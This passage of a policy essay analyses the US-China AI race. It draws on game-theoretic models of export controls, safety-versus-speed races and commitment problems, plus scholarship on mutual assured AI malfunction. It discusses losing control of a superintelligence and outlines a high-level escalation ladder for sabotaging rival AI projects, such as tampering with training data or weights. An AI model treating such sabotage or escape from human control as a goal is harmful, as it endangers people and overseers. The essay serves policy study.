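If *v* is 100 on both sides, each makes an effort of 25. A control that doubles the rival's cost lowers its *v* to 50, and its effort falls to about 11. If announcing the control also doubles the rival's stakes, its *v* returns to 100 and its effort to 25, but it now spends 50 on that effort. If the stakes triple instead, its effort rises to 36. The table shows these cases and one in between, with the leader's stakes fixed at 100 and its cost at 1.

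| | Rival's effort | Rival's spending | Leader's effort | Rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No control** | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| **Rival's cost doubles** | 11 | 22 | 22 | 33% |
| **Cost doubles, stakes rise by half** | 18 | 37 | 24 | 43% |
| **Cost and stakes both double** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| **Cost doubles, stakes triple** | 36 | 72 | 24 | 60% |

In this model, a control speeds up the rival only if it raises the stakes by a larger proportion than it raises the cost. This is true whichever side starts ahead, because the rival's effort always rises with its own *v* if the leader's *v* stays the same.

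Spending rises much more easily than effort. When the cost of each unit of effort doubles, a 10 per cent increase in the stakes is enough to push spending above its original level. If the stakes rise by half, spending goes up by 47 per cent while effort falls by 27 per cent. In that case, someone who looked only at Chinese AI budgets would see acceleration even though a count of training runs would show a slowdown.

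A control on chips also raises the cost of a unit of effort by less than it raises the price of chips, because it doesn't make engineers, electricity or data more expensive. Suppose chips make up half the cost. If a control triples their price, the cost of effort doubles, and the announcement would have to more than double the stakes Beijing perceives to outweigh that. If smugglers and foreign data centres keep the price increase down to 50 per cent, the cost of effort rises by only a quarter, and a fairly small increase in the perceived stakes would outweigh it. Given the same alarming justification, a leaky ban is therefore more likely to backfire than a tight one.

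The change in the stakes is harder to estimate. Existential framing might multiply *V* several times if Beijing had thought of AI as one industry among many, but it would add little if Beijing already regarded the contest as decisive, as its 2017 plan may suggest. Nobody has measured how much American statements changed the value Chinese leaders put on winning, so the formula can't settle the dispute.

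Costs and stakes can also change at different times. Suppose that a control doubles both, and Washington then relents and lets the rival buy chips at the old price. If the rival's fears don't subside, its *v* stays at 200 and its effort is 44, compared with 25 if Washington had never acted. Supporters of tight controls and opponents of any controls should both dislike this combination of restored access and lasting fear. American policy since 2025 has partly followed this pattern, as the government reopened sales of the H20 and H200 while its officials still talked of dominance.

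### Discouragement, and what the contest model omits

The discouragement effect also appears in this model. If both sides start with stakes of 100 and the leader's stakes double, the leader's effort rises from 25 to 44. The rival's effort falls from 25 to 22 because each extra unit now improves its chances less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites earlier work on patent races in which large gaps discouraged the firms that were behind.

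Talk of an existential contest reaches American voters and investors as well as Chinese officials. If such talk doubles the stakes for both sides while the control doubles the rival's cost, the rival's effort is 22 and the leader's is 44. The rival slows down slightly, so the objection that controls speed it up does not hold here. But total effort rises from 50 to 67 because the Americans try much harder, which is a poor result for anyone who wanted the lead so that they could go more slowly.

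The model's most serious omission is that a ban guarantees customers to domestic chipmakers. The formula takes the rival's cost as given, but chipmakers that gain customers also gain revenue and experience, so their costs may fall over time. If they fell far enough that a unit of the rival's effort cost 0.8 instead of the original 1, the rival would make an effort of 31 even with unchanged stakes. This would be hard to achieve, because domestic chips would have to become better value than the banned imports, and the controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to prevent that. But this is how a control could slow Chinese AI for several years and speed it up later.

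The formula also assumes that a rival can always buy more effort if it pays the higher price. A ban that stopped chips from reaching China would act more like a cap on effort. A rival with only enough compute for 11 units of effort couldn't reach 36, however much it wanted to win. It would probably spend the extra money on building its own chips or on methods that need less compute.

The Chinese government and Chinese companies also have different motives. Alibaba buys chips mainly to make money, so a speech in Washington that frightens a Party official may not change the company's investment plan unless the state responds with subsidies or orders. An announcement can therefore make winning matter more to the government well before it changes what the laboratories do.

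### Races in which speed costs safety

In a Tullock contest, a side that tries harder risks only its own money. Most models of an AI race add a shared danger and let a contestant get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

Later researchers have mostly built on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of working and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

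When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower can overtake only by letting its own safety fall below 0.3, and a win at that level is worth no more than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.3, so the follower has no reason to gamble. If enmity is 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success and would take any risk to win. The leader then has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to prevent the follower from overtaking.

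The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to both sides in the dispute over controls. A longer lead allows more caution, and a lead at least as large as the enmity allows complete caution. But a policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves the leader as reckless as before. As in the Tullock contest, the result depends on whether the control increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases the enmity. However, the model leaves out investment. It draws each team's capability at random, so the follower can speed up only by skimping on safety.

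They also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, with two teams whose capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster at maximum enmity is 75 per cent if nobody knows how capable anyone is and 83 per cent if everyone knows. Halving the enmity lowers these to 50 and 67 per cent. The percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Still, the result suggests that trying to calm a race through openness could make it more dangerous, since public benchmarks and inspections show each side how close the other is.

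Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, are more optimistic about openness. When countries learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close together. On balance, public knowledge is safer than each country knowing only its own capability, except when the race is highly decisive, so that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as a race can be, because the team with the highest score always wins. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, the real race may be close to that exception.

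In the same research, Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the discouragement effect to AI races. They note that a country may stop competing for the prize once it learns that it is far behind, which lowers the risk, whereas one that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. An honest statement that the American lead is large could therefore have a calming effect, unlike a warning that China is catching up.

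### Followers that are neither close nor far behind

Stafford and colleagues looked more closely at the follower. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a dangerous technology by chance over many periods. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. Deploying a version that is more powerful relative to what the state understands raises its chance of winning, but also raises the chance of a disaster that harms both states.

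A very weak follower leaves the risky technology alone, because it would probably lose even if it cut corners. A follower that isn't very hostile also leaves it alone. But when enmity is high and the follower is capable enough to have a chance of winning, it cuts corners, which may push the leader to take more risks too. In that case the danger falls if the follower catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race. Runners far behind accept defeat and runners who are level don't want to risk disqualification, but those only somewhat behind can win by taking a short cut.

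This means that export controls with a small effect can be worse than controls with a large effect or none. A hostile rival that falls from level to slightly behind has a reason to gamble, but most of that reason disappears if it falls far behind. China is six or seven months behind on recent estimates, but the model has only three levels of knowledge and doesn't measure gaps in time, so we can't tell from it whether China counts as slightly or far behind.

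Stafford and colleagues also warn that using a lead for safety research can make disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each deployment has less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above that level, the follower can hold back. Research that lowers the risk per deployment from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster, because more states use the technology. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the overall chance.

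In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states choosing between racing and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that a pause removes it. They vary the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. The model has four possible outcomes.

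- Both states race. This is most likely when they are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both pause, because they think losing control would be so costly that winning isn't worth the risk.
- Either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the follower races, because the leader will probably win anyway and the follower sees a small chance to overtake.

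A successful chip control widens the gap, so it could turn a race between equals into one in which the United States pauses and China doesn't. That would suit Amodei's plan better than the present situation. But American talk of total victory makes winning seem more advantageous, which makes both countries harder to persuade to pause. Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence comes mainly from Western polls and open letters, which reveal little about opinion in Beijing. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

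*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries with no gap between them. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less care over risks. Exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence, which will give it an advantage. If that advantage is larger than the perceived risks of acceleration, both accelerate. If the risks are larger, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

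An example with invented numbers shows why this can be a trap. Suppose being first is worth 10 more than being second, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points but adds danger that leaves it worse off by 1. Whatever the other country does, accelerating gains 2.5 and loses 1, so both accelerate. Their chances are then even again, and each is worse off by 1 than if neither had accelerated. Now suppose a chip control reduces the benefit of accelerating to 5 percentage points for China. Accelerating would gain China only 0.5, less than the 1 it would lose, so it would keep to the baseline pace unless its stakes more than doubled. A control could therefore remove China's incentive to race where no promise from Washington would.

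The RAND report doesn't draw this conclusion, and it models the countries as equals. In the models by Armstrong, Stafford and Roussel and their colleagues, the gap between rivals is given at the start, so no government creates it with a ban that the rival then resents. A 2023 study by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, which Abraham and colleagues cite, probably comes closest to modelling an export control. It examines how changes in the cost of compute affect cooperation. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

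A control can also remove something that a leader might offer. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact that needs no outside enforcer, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when the rewards of being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is within a certain range. A leader that maximises its lead could push the gap outside that range.

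### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. The title refers to proposals for an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The case for such a project assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including a way round other countries' nuclear deterrents, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

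The rival may start a war. If superintelligence would leave China at the mercy of the United States, China has reason to attack the American project before it is finished.

Losing control of an AI system would be both worse and more likely if the system were powerful enough to give a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat the armed forces of the great powers would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to outclass every other advanced AI system, which suggests that its abilities would have grown very quickly. Researchers would then have little time to develop new methods of control, and even less in a race.

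Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would endanger American democracy. The few people in charge of it would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country gained over its rivals. Building it quickly and in secret would give the public little chance to prevent this.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will, which is far below the thresholds in the previous section's examples. This is why they think verification doesn't have to be perfect. But the threshold is low because they chose numbers that make holding back alone only slightly worse than a mutual race, which makes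 sense only for a government that expects a race to be catastrophic.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples is less favourable to restraint. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which Washington considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival goes ahead. An agreement could reverse that decision by cutting the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent, but so could a chip control that left China unable to build one. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a crash programme than against export controls. They acknowledge that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

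Amodei and Aschenbrenner would reply that a large lead leaves room for caution, and several of the models support them. In the Tullock contest, the leader reduces its effort slightly when its rival's costs rise. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes more safety precautions as its lead grows, and a clear leader in Roussel and colleagues' model may choose to pause.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival would attack before such a race was over. It might hold off if it hadn't grasped what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to race either. It might also hold off if the Americans could hide their progress, but the data centres and their electricity use would reveal the project. Otherwise, they argue, it would hold off only if it thought it had a good chance of winning, which means that the race would be close and the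 leader would have no time to spare. If China can steal the research through espionage, the lead disappears, and if it can't, China has a stronger reason to attack.

This answer leaves out a rival that expects to lose but fears American retaliation too much to attack. Katzke and Futerman admit that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence, so they have to assume that China would risk a limited strike or cyberattack, expecting the war to stay limited. China might not take that risk. A rival might also prefer a settlement if it trusted the terms. Their reasoning shows that holding a large lead could be dangerous, but not that it would be impossible.

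The answer also depends on whether the advantage is decisive. If AI brings important but gradual military gains, China has much less reason to attack, and the United States could hold a long lead in relative safety. The United States would also lose less by falling behind for a while. Advocates who claim only gradual gains avoid this problem, but they can no longer use the fear of permanent subjugation to justify the largest possible lead.

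How much caution a lead allows depends on its length in months. During very fast progress, a six-month lead might mean an enormous difference in capability, but the leader could still pause for only six months. Safety research that depends on people running tests and thinking about the results would not speed up as much as capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours an international halt, and its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that an American national project would also need ways to measure its lead and to recognise when its own plan had become too dangerous. A government that misjudged its lead could pause for too long or hurry unnecessarily.

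AI leads have also been short-lived. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He uses this to argue against politicians who want to abolish safety rules to move faster, but it is also evidence against a plan that needs a lead of several years. It is weaker evidence against export controls, because their supporters can argue that tighter controls would have kept the gap wider. Percentage gaps on tests can also shrink simply because the leading systems are close to full marks.

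The reply to the Manhattan Trap is therefore stronger for modest precautions, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, than for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary.

Even a leader with time to spare can make only its own project safer. Roussel and colleagues attach a 15 per cent risk of disaster to racing. This example assumes that any disaster would come from whichever country finished first. If the United States pauses and China races on with a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, the risk falls from 15 per cent to 4.5 per cent. A chip control that cut China's chance to 10 per cent would lower the risk to 1.5 per cent. But if announcing the control made China try much harder and raised its chance to 50 per cent, the risk would be 7.5 per cent, and the United States would have an even chance of losing the race.

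## Whether a leader can be believed when it promises to negotiate later

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want the United States to pull ahead first and negotiate with China afterwards. Even if Chinese leaders thought both men were sincere, they would have reason to doubt that a future American government would keep the bargain once it no longer needed China's consent. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state can't bind itself to terms that it will later have the power and the motive to break.

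### Why sincerity is not enough

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree about how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this. They may hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, because bluffing can win them better terms. Or they may see a deal that suits both but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

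In the security dilemma, states distrust each other because they can't be sure of each other's motives. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack even when both states understand each other perfectly and agree about which is stronger, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. His example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise wasn't worth making because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there without Austria being able to object.

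Better information about American intentions therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Even if a president proved that he wished China well, Beijing would still have to consider what his successors might do with a decisive advantage. China counts as the declining side here even if its AI improves every year, because decline is measured relative to the United States.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced several kinds of bargaining breakdown to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that expects to be much stronger soon has to make concessions to its rival in the meantime, and may have to continue them for years. Once it is strong, it will want to stop, so it can credibly promise its rival only what it could not then take by force. The rival will act now if it can secure more by doing so.

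### Dividing 100 a year

Suppose the United States and China divide 100 points each year, representing everything they dispute. If China acts now, it secures 30 points a year permanently, net of losses. If it waits, the United States pulls ahead and can hold China to 0 from next year on. To persuade China to wait, the United States offers it all 100 points this year.

China's answer depends on *δ*, the value it puts on a benefit next year as a fraction of the same benefit now. If *δ* is 0.9, a benefit of 30 next year is worth 27 today.

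- Acting now is worth 30 + 30*δ* + 30*δ*² and so on, which adds up to 30/(1 − *δ*).
- Waiting is worth 100, all of it this year.
- Acting is better when 30/(1 − *δ*) > 100, or *δ* > 0.7.

At 0.9, acting is worth 300, three times the most generous offer the United States can make this year. If conflict wasted 20 of the 100 each year, the United States would get only 50, so both countries would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35. But the United States could take the 35 as well once it was ahead.

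Now suppose something guarantees China a share *s* every year from next year on. At a *δ* of 0.9, those future shares are worth 9*s* today, so waiting is worth 100 + 9*s*. This equals the 300 from acting when *s* is about 22. If the United States offered 60 this year instead of 100, *s* would have to be about 27.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose what China could secure by acting fell by 5 a year, from 30 to 0 over six years. Acting now would be worth 300 to China, while a position worth 250 next year is worth 225 today, so China would need 75 this year to wait. The amount it needed would then fall by 5 each year, and the United States could always give that much. China would end up with nothing without ever having had a reason to act. If its position instead fell from 30 to 20 in a single year, China would need 120 to wait, which is more than the 100 available.

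How much the United States and China would need to trust each other to negotiate depends partly on how quickly AI advances. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to come "from a thousand incremental steps" and to reach different fields at different times, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance. If he is right, the two countries could strike a series of small bargains without much trust. But if AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, China's position could collapse too fast for such bargains.

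### How much nuclear weapons guarantee

The example also assumes that a leader in AI could hold China to 0. Fearon doubts this in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a much larger economy but has been unable to make the Kim regime give up its weapons.

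To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make a disarming first strike reliable or provide a nearly perfect defence. For a first strike to work, thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test them all together. If missile defences became good enough, the other side could smuggle bombs in or hide them on the seabed. Fearon concludes that the country leading in AI would gain only limited leverage over another nuclear power.

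If Fearon is right, China already has a guarantee that doesn't depend on an American promise. If it protects at least 22 of the 100, China can safely wait. But nuclear threats protect only what a government would plausibly risk destruction for, such as its territory and its rule. They do little to defend export markets or influence over third countries, and Fearon expects AI to help armies fight over less vital territory. The size of the guarantee therefore depends on how much of the dispute China regards as vital.

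The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* takes the opposite view. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. No group of countries could then punish it for breaking its word, so every treaty it had already signed would depend on its goodwill. The figure is the author's personal estimate, but the commitment problem would matter as long as Beijing found the figure plausible.

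### What China could do if it disbelieved the offer

China could race as far as its supply of chips allowed, steal American research or models, sabotage American projects, or attack them openly. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote a chapter in the Perry World House volume, thinks China's leaders might be content to let the Americans build artificial general intelligence first and then copy it, expecting to put it to better use. A government with that plan would spy on American laboratories but would not want to wreck them.

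The less an action would destroy, the smaller the shift in power needed to provoke it. In Powell's model, two patient states fight when one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth, the rise has to exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough, which suggests that preventive nuclear war would never be worthwhile. An action that destroyed 5 per cent would need a rise of only about five points. That last figure is a loose guide, because the model describes a fight to the finish and sabotage only delays a rival. Still, China might respond to a modest American lead with sabotage even if it would never consider war.

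In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that countries can deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control, its rivals would disable its project, and because every government expects this, none tries. They argue that this situation already exists. An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible from space, they say, and China would not wait to see whether the Americans dominated it or lost control of their system.

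Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with espionage. Next, agents or hackers tamper with training data and model weights, or quietly make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, then missile strikes on the same targets, and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, since an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

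In the worked example, MAIM lets China keep its power to act every year, so the United States can never hold China to 0. China wouldn't have to believe an American promise, because it could stop the United States from becoming strong enough to break that promise. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat gives each side leverage to demand inspections, which would help each side leave ordinary data centres alone.

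*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from RAND, criticizes MAIM, and Mazarr summarizes the objections in a later essay. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to act. A country that reached superintelligence quickly might also be able to block the attack. They fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government studying the other's projects for signs of danger. Mazarr adds that the Cold War analogy is backwards, because nuclear deterrence worked when neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both to stay ready to do so.

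The objection about hundreds of targets is strong against a campaign to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but weaker against covert interference with one large training run, which Hendrycks and colleagues prefer. The lack of a clear threshold is a bigger problem for them, because a government that can't tell when its rival is about to pull away may act too late or for no reason. Barnett and Scher raise the related concern that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet open enough for foreign governments to see their progress and disrupt it.

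### How likely a preventive attack is

Mueller points out that a government that fears an American lead will attack only if it also thinks an attack would succeed with tolerable consequences, and it may doubt this even if its fear is intense. A 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examines the danger of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they write that either country would find it hard to justify war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. Burdette and Mueller also helped write an article on six ways AI could cause the next big war, though according to its title, it probably won't.

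Rendall and colleagues are less reassured when one country's systems are visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and China might take a similar risk to avoid permanent inferiority. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

The leader may have a reason to attack too. Mueller cites Burdette and Demelash on the danger that a state with artificial general intelligence would attack its competitors to keep its advantage. If the Chinese government accepted an American promise to negotiate later, it would also have to trust the United States not to sabotage Chinese projects in the meantime.

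On this evidence, open attack looks unlikely as long as progress is gradual and both countries can retaliate. Theft and covert sabotage seem much more plausible, because they cost less and the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. Of the three, only successful theft would necessarily make Chinese AI advance faster than it otherwise would.

### Ways to make the promise credible

A government can try to prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argued that a gesture reassures if a trustworthy state would make it and an untrustworthy one would lose too much by doing so. Suppose a deal with China is worth 20 to the United States, and getting it requires giving up some military use of AI. The United States would lose 5 by giving this up if it wants only security, but 40 if it was planning to dominate China.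 Only the first kind of American government would accept the loss, so accepting it gives China evidence that the United States wants only security.

Promises alone are much less convincing. Mazarr suggests that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but he admits that they don't trust each other enough for such promises to solve the problem. Selling H200 chips to China also shows little about American intentions, because the American government takes a quarter of the proceeds, and a government that cared only about money would do the same. Fearon's argument also points to a limit of Kydd's method. A sacrifice can show what the present government wants, but the temptation to break the bargain comes later, when a different government may be in power.

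Assurances matter just as much when one side uses threats, because a demand to stop doing something works only if the target believes that stopping will spare it the punishment. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. Reid Pauly calls this problem the assurance dilemma, in which the target expects to suffer whether it complies or not. If the United States used chip controls to push China towards a safety agreement, Beijing would want to know which controls would end when it signed. Washington has justified its controls on several grounds, and addressing one would leave the others in place.

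Verification could show each side whether the other was keeping an agreement. This would also address the American fear that China might use a pause to catch up and then leave the agreement. But inspections open enough to catch a cheat may also reveal how to attack or outcompete the inspected country, as Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this to AI in the Perry World House volume. International inspectors who visit a nuclear power station learn little about the host's conventional forces, but inspectors of an AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose military and commercial secrets. Amodei's waiting period would be hard to verify for the same reason, since inspectors would have to see how a company used its best models in its own research.

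Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code on the spot and report only whether it broke the rules. They call the idea speculative, and each side would have to trust the inspecting system. Vaynman and Volpe think attempts to control AI itself will fail. They recommend keeping military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for instance by running them on separate hardware and networks. The superpowers did something similar when they put their nuclear missiles in remote underground silos and kept their space rockets above ground. Such measures would help with particular weapons but wouldn't reveal how close a laboratory was to superintelligence. Even perfect verification wouldn't stop a leader strong enough to cheat openly.

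The two countries could also agree on terms before either has pulled away. Neither would yet know how strong its position would be, and a later breach would be obvious to everyone. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention on AI. It would help with the commitment problem only if it produced terms while other countries could still penalize a breach heavily. Early terms do nothing to restrain a country that later becomes strong enough to ignore them. They may also fit the technology poorly by the time they apply, which would give the leader a respectable reason to renegotiate.

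Sharing the benefits could give China something to lose by breaking off cooperation, but Washington could stop an annual payment from American AI profits whenever it wished. Fearon's analysis points to a stronger method, in which the rising state hands over or limits some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. A state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. For AI, this could mean giving China chips, a share in data centres on neutral territory or access to the best models. If those assets let China secure about 22 of the 100 for itself, it could wait without trusting anyone.

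This method conflicts most directly with a lead-preserving strategy. The assets that would make an American promise believable are the ones the controls keep from China, and transferring them would shorten the lead. It could also give dangerous capabilities to a government that Amodei expects to take fewer precautions. Barnett and Scher list benefit sharing and credible promises of non-aggression as possible routes from mutual sabotage to an agreement, but present both as research questions.

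A more modest form of openness is to let outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators since his first essay, and that the White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. But evaluators would persuade Beijing only if it trusted them. A Chinese or neutral evaluator with an employee's access would worry American officials who already accuse Chinese developers of copying Claude. Evaluators also check companies, while the promise China cares about most would come from the American government.

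*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers how technology might make the commitment credible. A superintelligence might refuse to help its own country subjugate others, or better lie detectors might show whether leaders meant to honour a treaty. A lie detector would reveal only what leaders intended at the time. A model that refused would be more useful, but only if its owners couldn't retrain or replace it. China would need access to the training process to be sure of that.

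### The case for negotiating from strength

Supporters of a lead can use the worked example to support their case. China needs a guaranteed share of 22 only because acting now would secure it 30. If chip controls reduced the gain from racing to 20, a guarantee of about 11 would be enough. If they reduced it to 10, China would accept the 100 this year and wait without any guarantee. A rival that expects to lose the race may accept terms it would have rejected when it thought it could win.

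For this to work, the United States would also have to make China's other options less attractive. Chip controls make racing harder but do nothing to prevent sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr also treats resilience as central and recommends dispersing and hardening AI facilities. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, because China can't enforce promises about a project it can't disrupt. In the example, resilience keeps the peace by leaving China without a better choice, though China may still object to the outcome and try to race or steal.

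An offer from a weak position could also fail. If China thought it was about to overtake the United States, it would have little reason to make concessions in exchange for American restraint. If it thought the Americans would slow down anyway, it could benefit without conceding anything. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty with no threat of force behind it would not last, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

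Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War offers evidence for the argument for negotiating from strength, but also a reason not to rely on it. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders made no real concessions, because they were confident of their strength and thought Japan would never dare to attack. Supporters of the argument can point out that Russia ignored offers from a country it considered weak. But Russia was the side that believed it held the lead, and its confidence kept it from offering terms Japan could accept. Japan attacked in 1904, although its chief of staff thought the chance of victory was only even.

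A lead is most useful for bargaining when it is large enough that the follower doubts racing is worthwhile, but small enough that the leader still gains from the follower's consent. With a larger lead, the leader can offer more but has less reason to deliver it. Waiting until the lead is secure therefore means negotiating when the leader's promises are hardest to believe. If the United States wants to use its advantage in negotiations, it has good reason to begin them early, with terms that take effect in stages.

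### Whether one American government can bind the next

Powell cites one Congress's inability to bind another as an example of a commitment problem. This is a practical concern for China. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed Biden's policy on chip exports and then its own, so a Chinese official who had planned around either policy would have been wrong within months.

A treaty would last longer than an executive order, but it would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and a later president could still leave it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a model for keeping rivals vulnerable to each other, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Fearon thinks the withdrawal helped prompt Russia to develop weapons that could evade missile defences, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. The treaty had restrained both countries for 30 years,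 and an AI agreement that lasted as long would be a great achievement. But China would need the guarantee most after the United States had pulled far ahead, when the United States would have the least to lose by leaving.

Public promises can also bind leaders, since voters may punish a president who breaks one. Fearon lists this risk of punishment among the main ways to make a statement believable. It works well for threats, because a president who backs down from one looks weak. It would probably do less to make a promise to relax controls on China believable, since many American voters and members of Congress might reward a president for breaking it.

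Powell's analysis of domestic factions gives Beijing another reason to be cautious. If winning a conflict would make a faction more likely to stay in office, it may choose conflict over a settlement that would be better for the country, even when the two countries would have reached a deal had each been a single actor. Chinese leaders also have political interests of their own, so the problem exists on both sides.

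Congress can do more to make restrictions last than to make relief last. If it writes chip controls into the defence bill, a president will need new legislation or a waiver to lift them, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales a president had promised. These laws would make the threat to keep chips from China more believable and any offer to resume sales less believable. A law could instead require the government to lift particular controls once inspectors confirmed that China had met stated conditions. A later Congress could repeal that law, but only openly, and China could then immediately stop complying.

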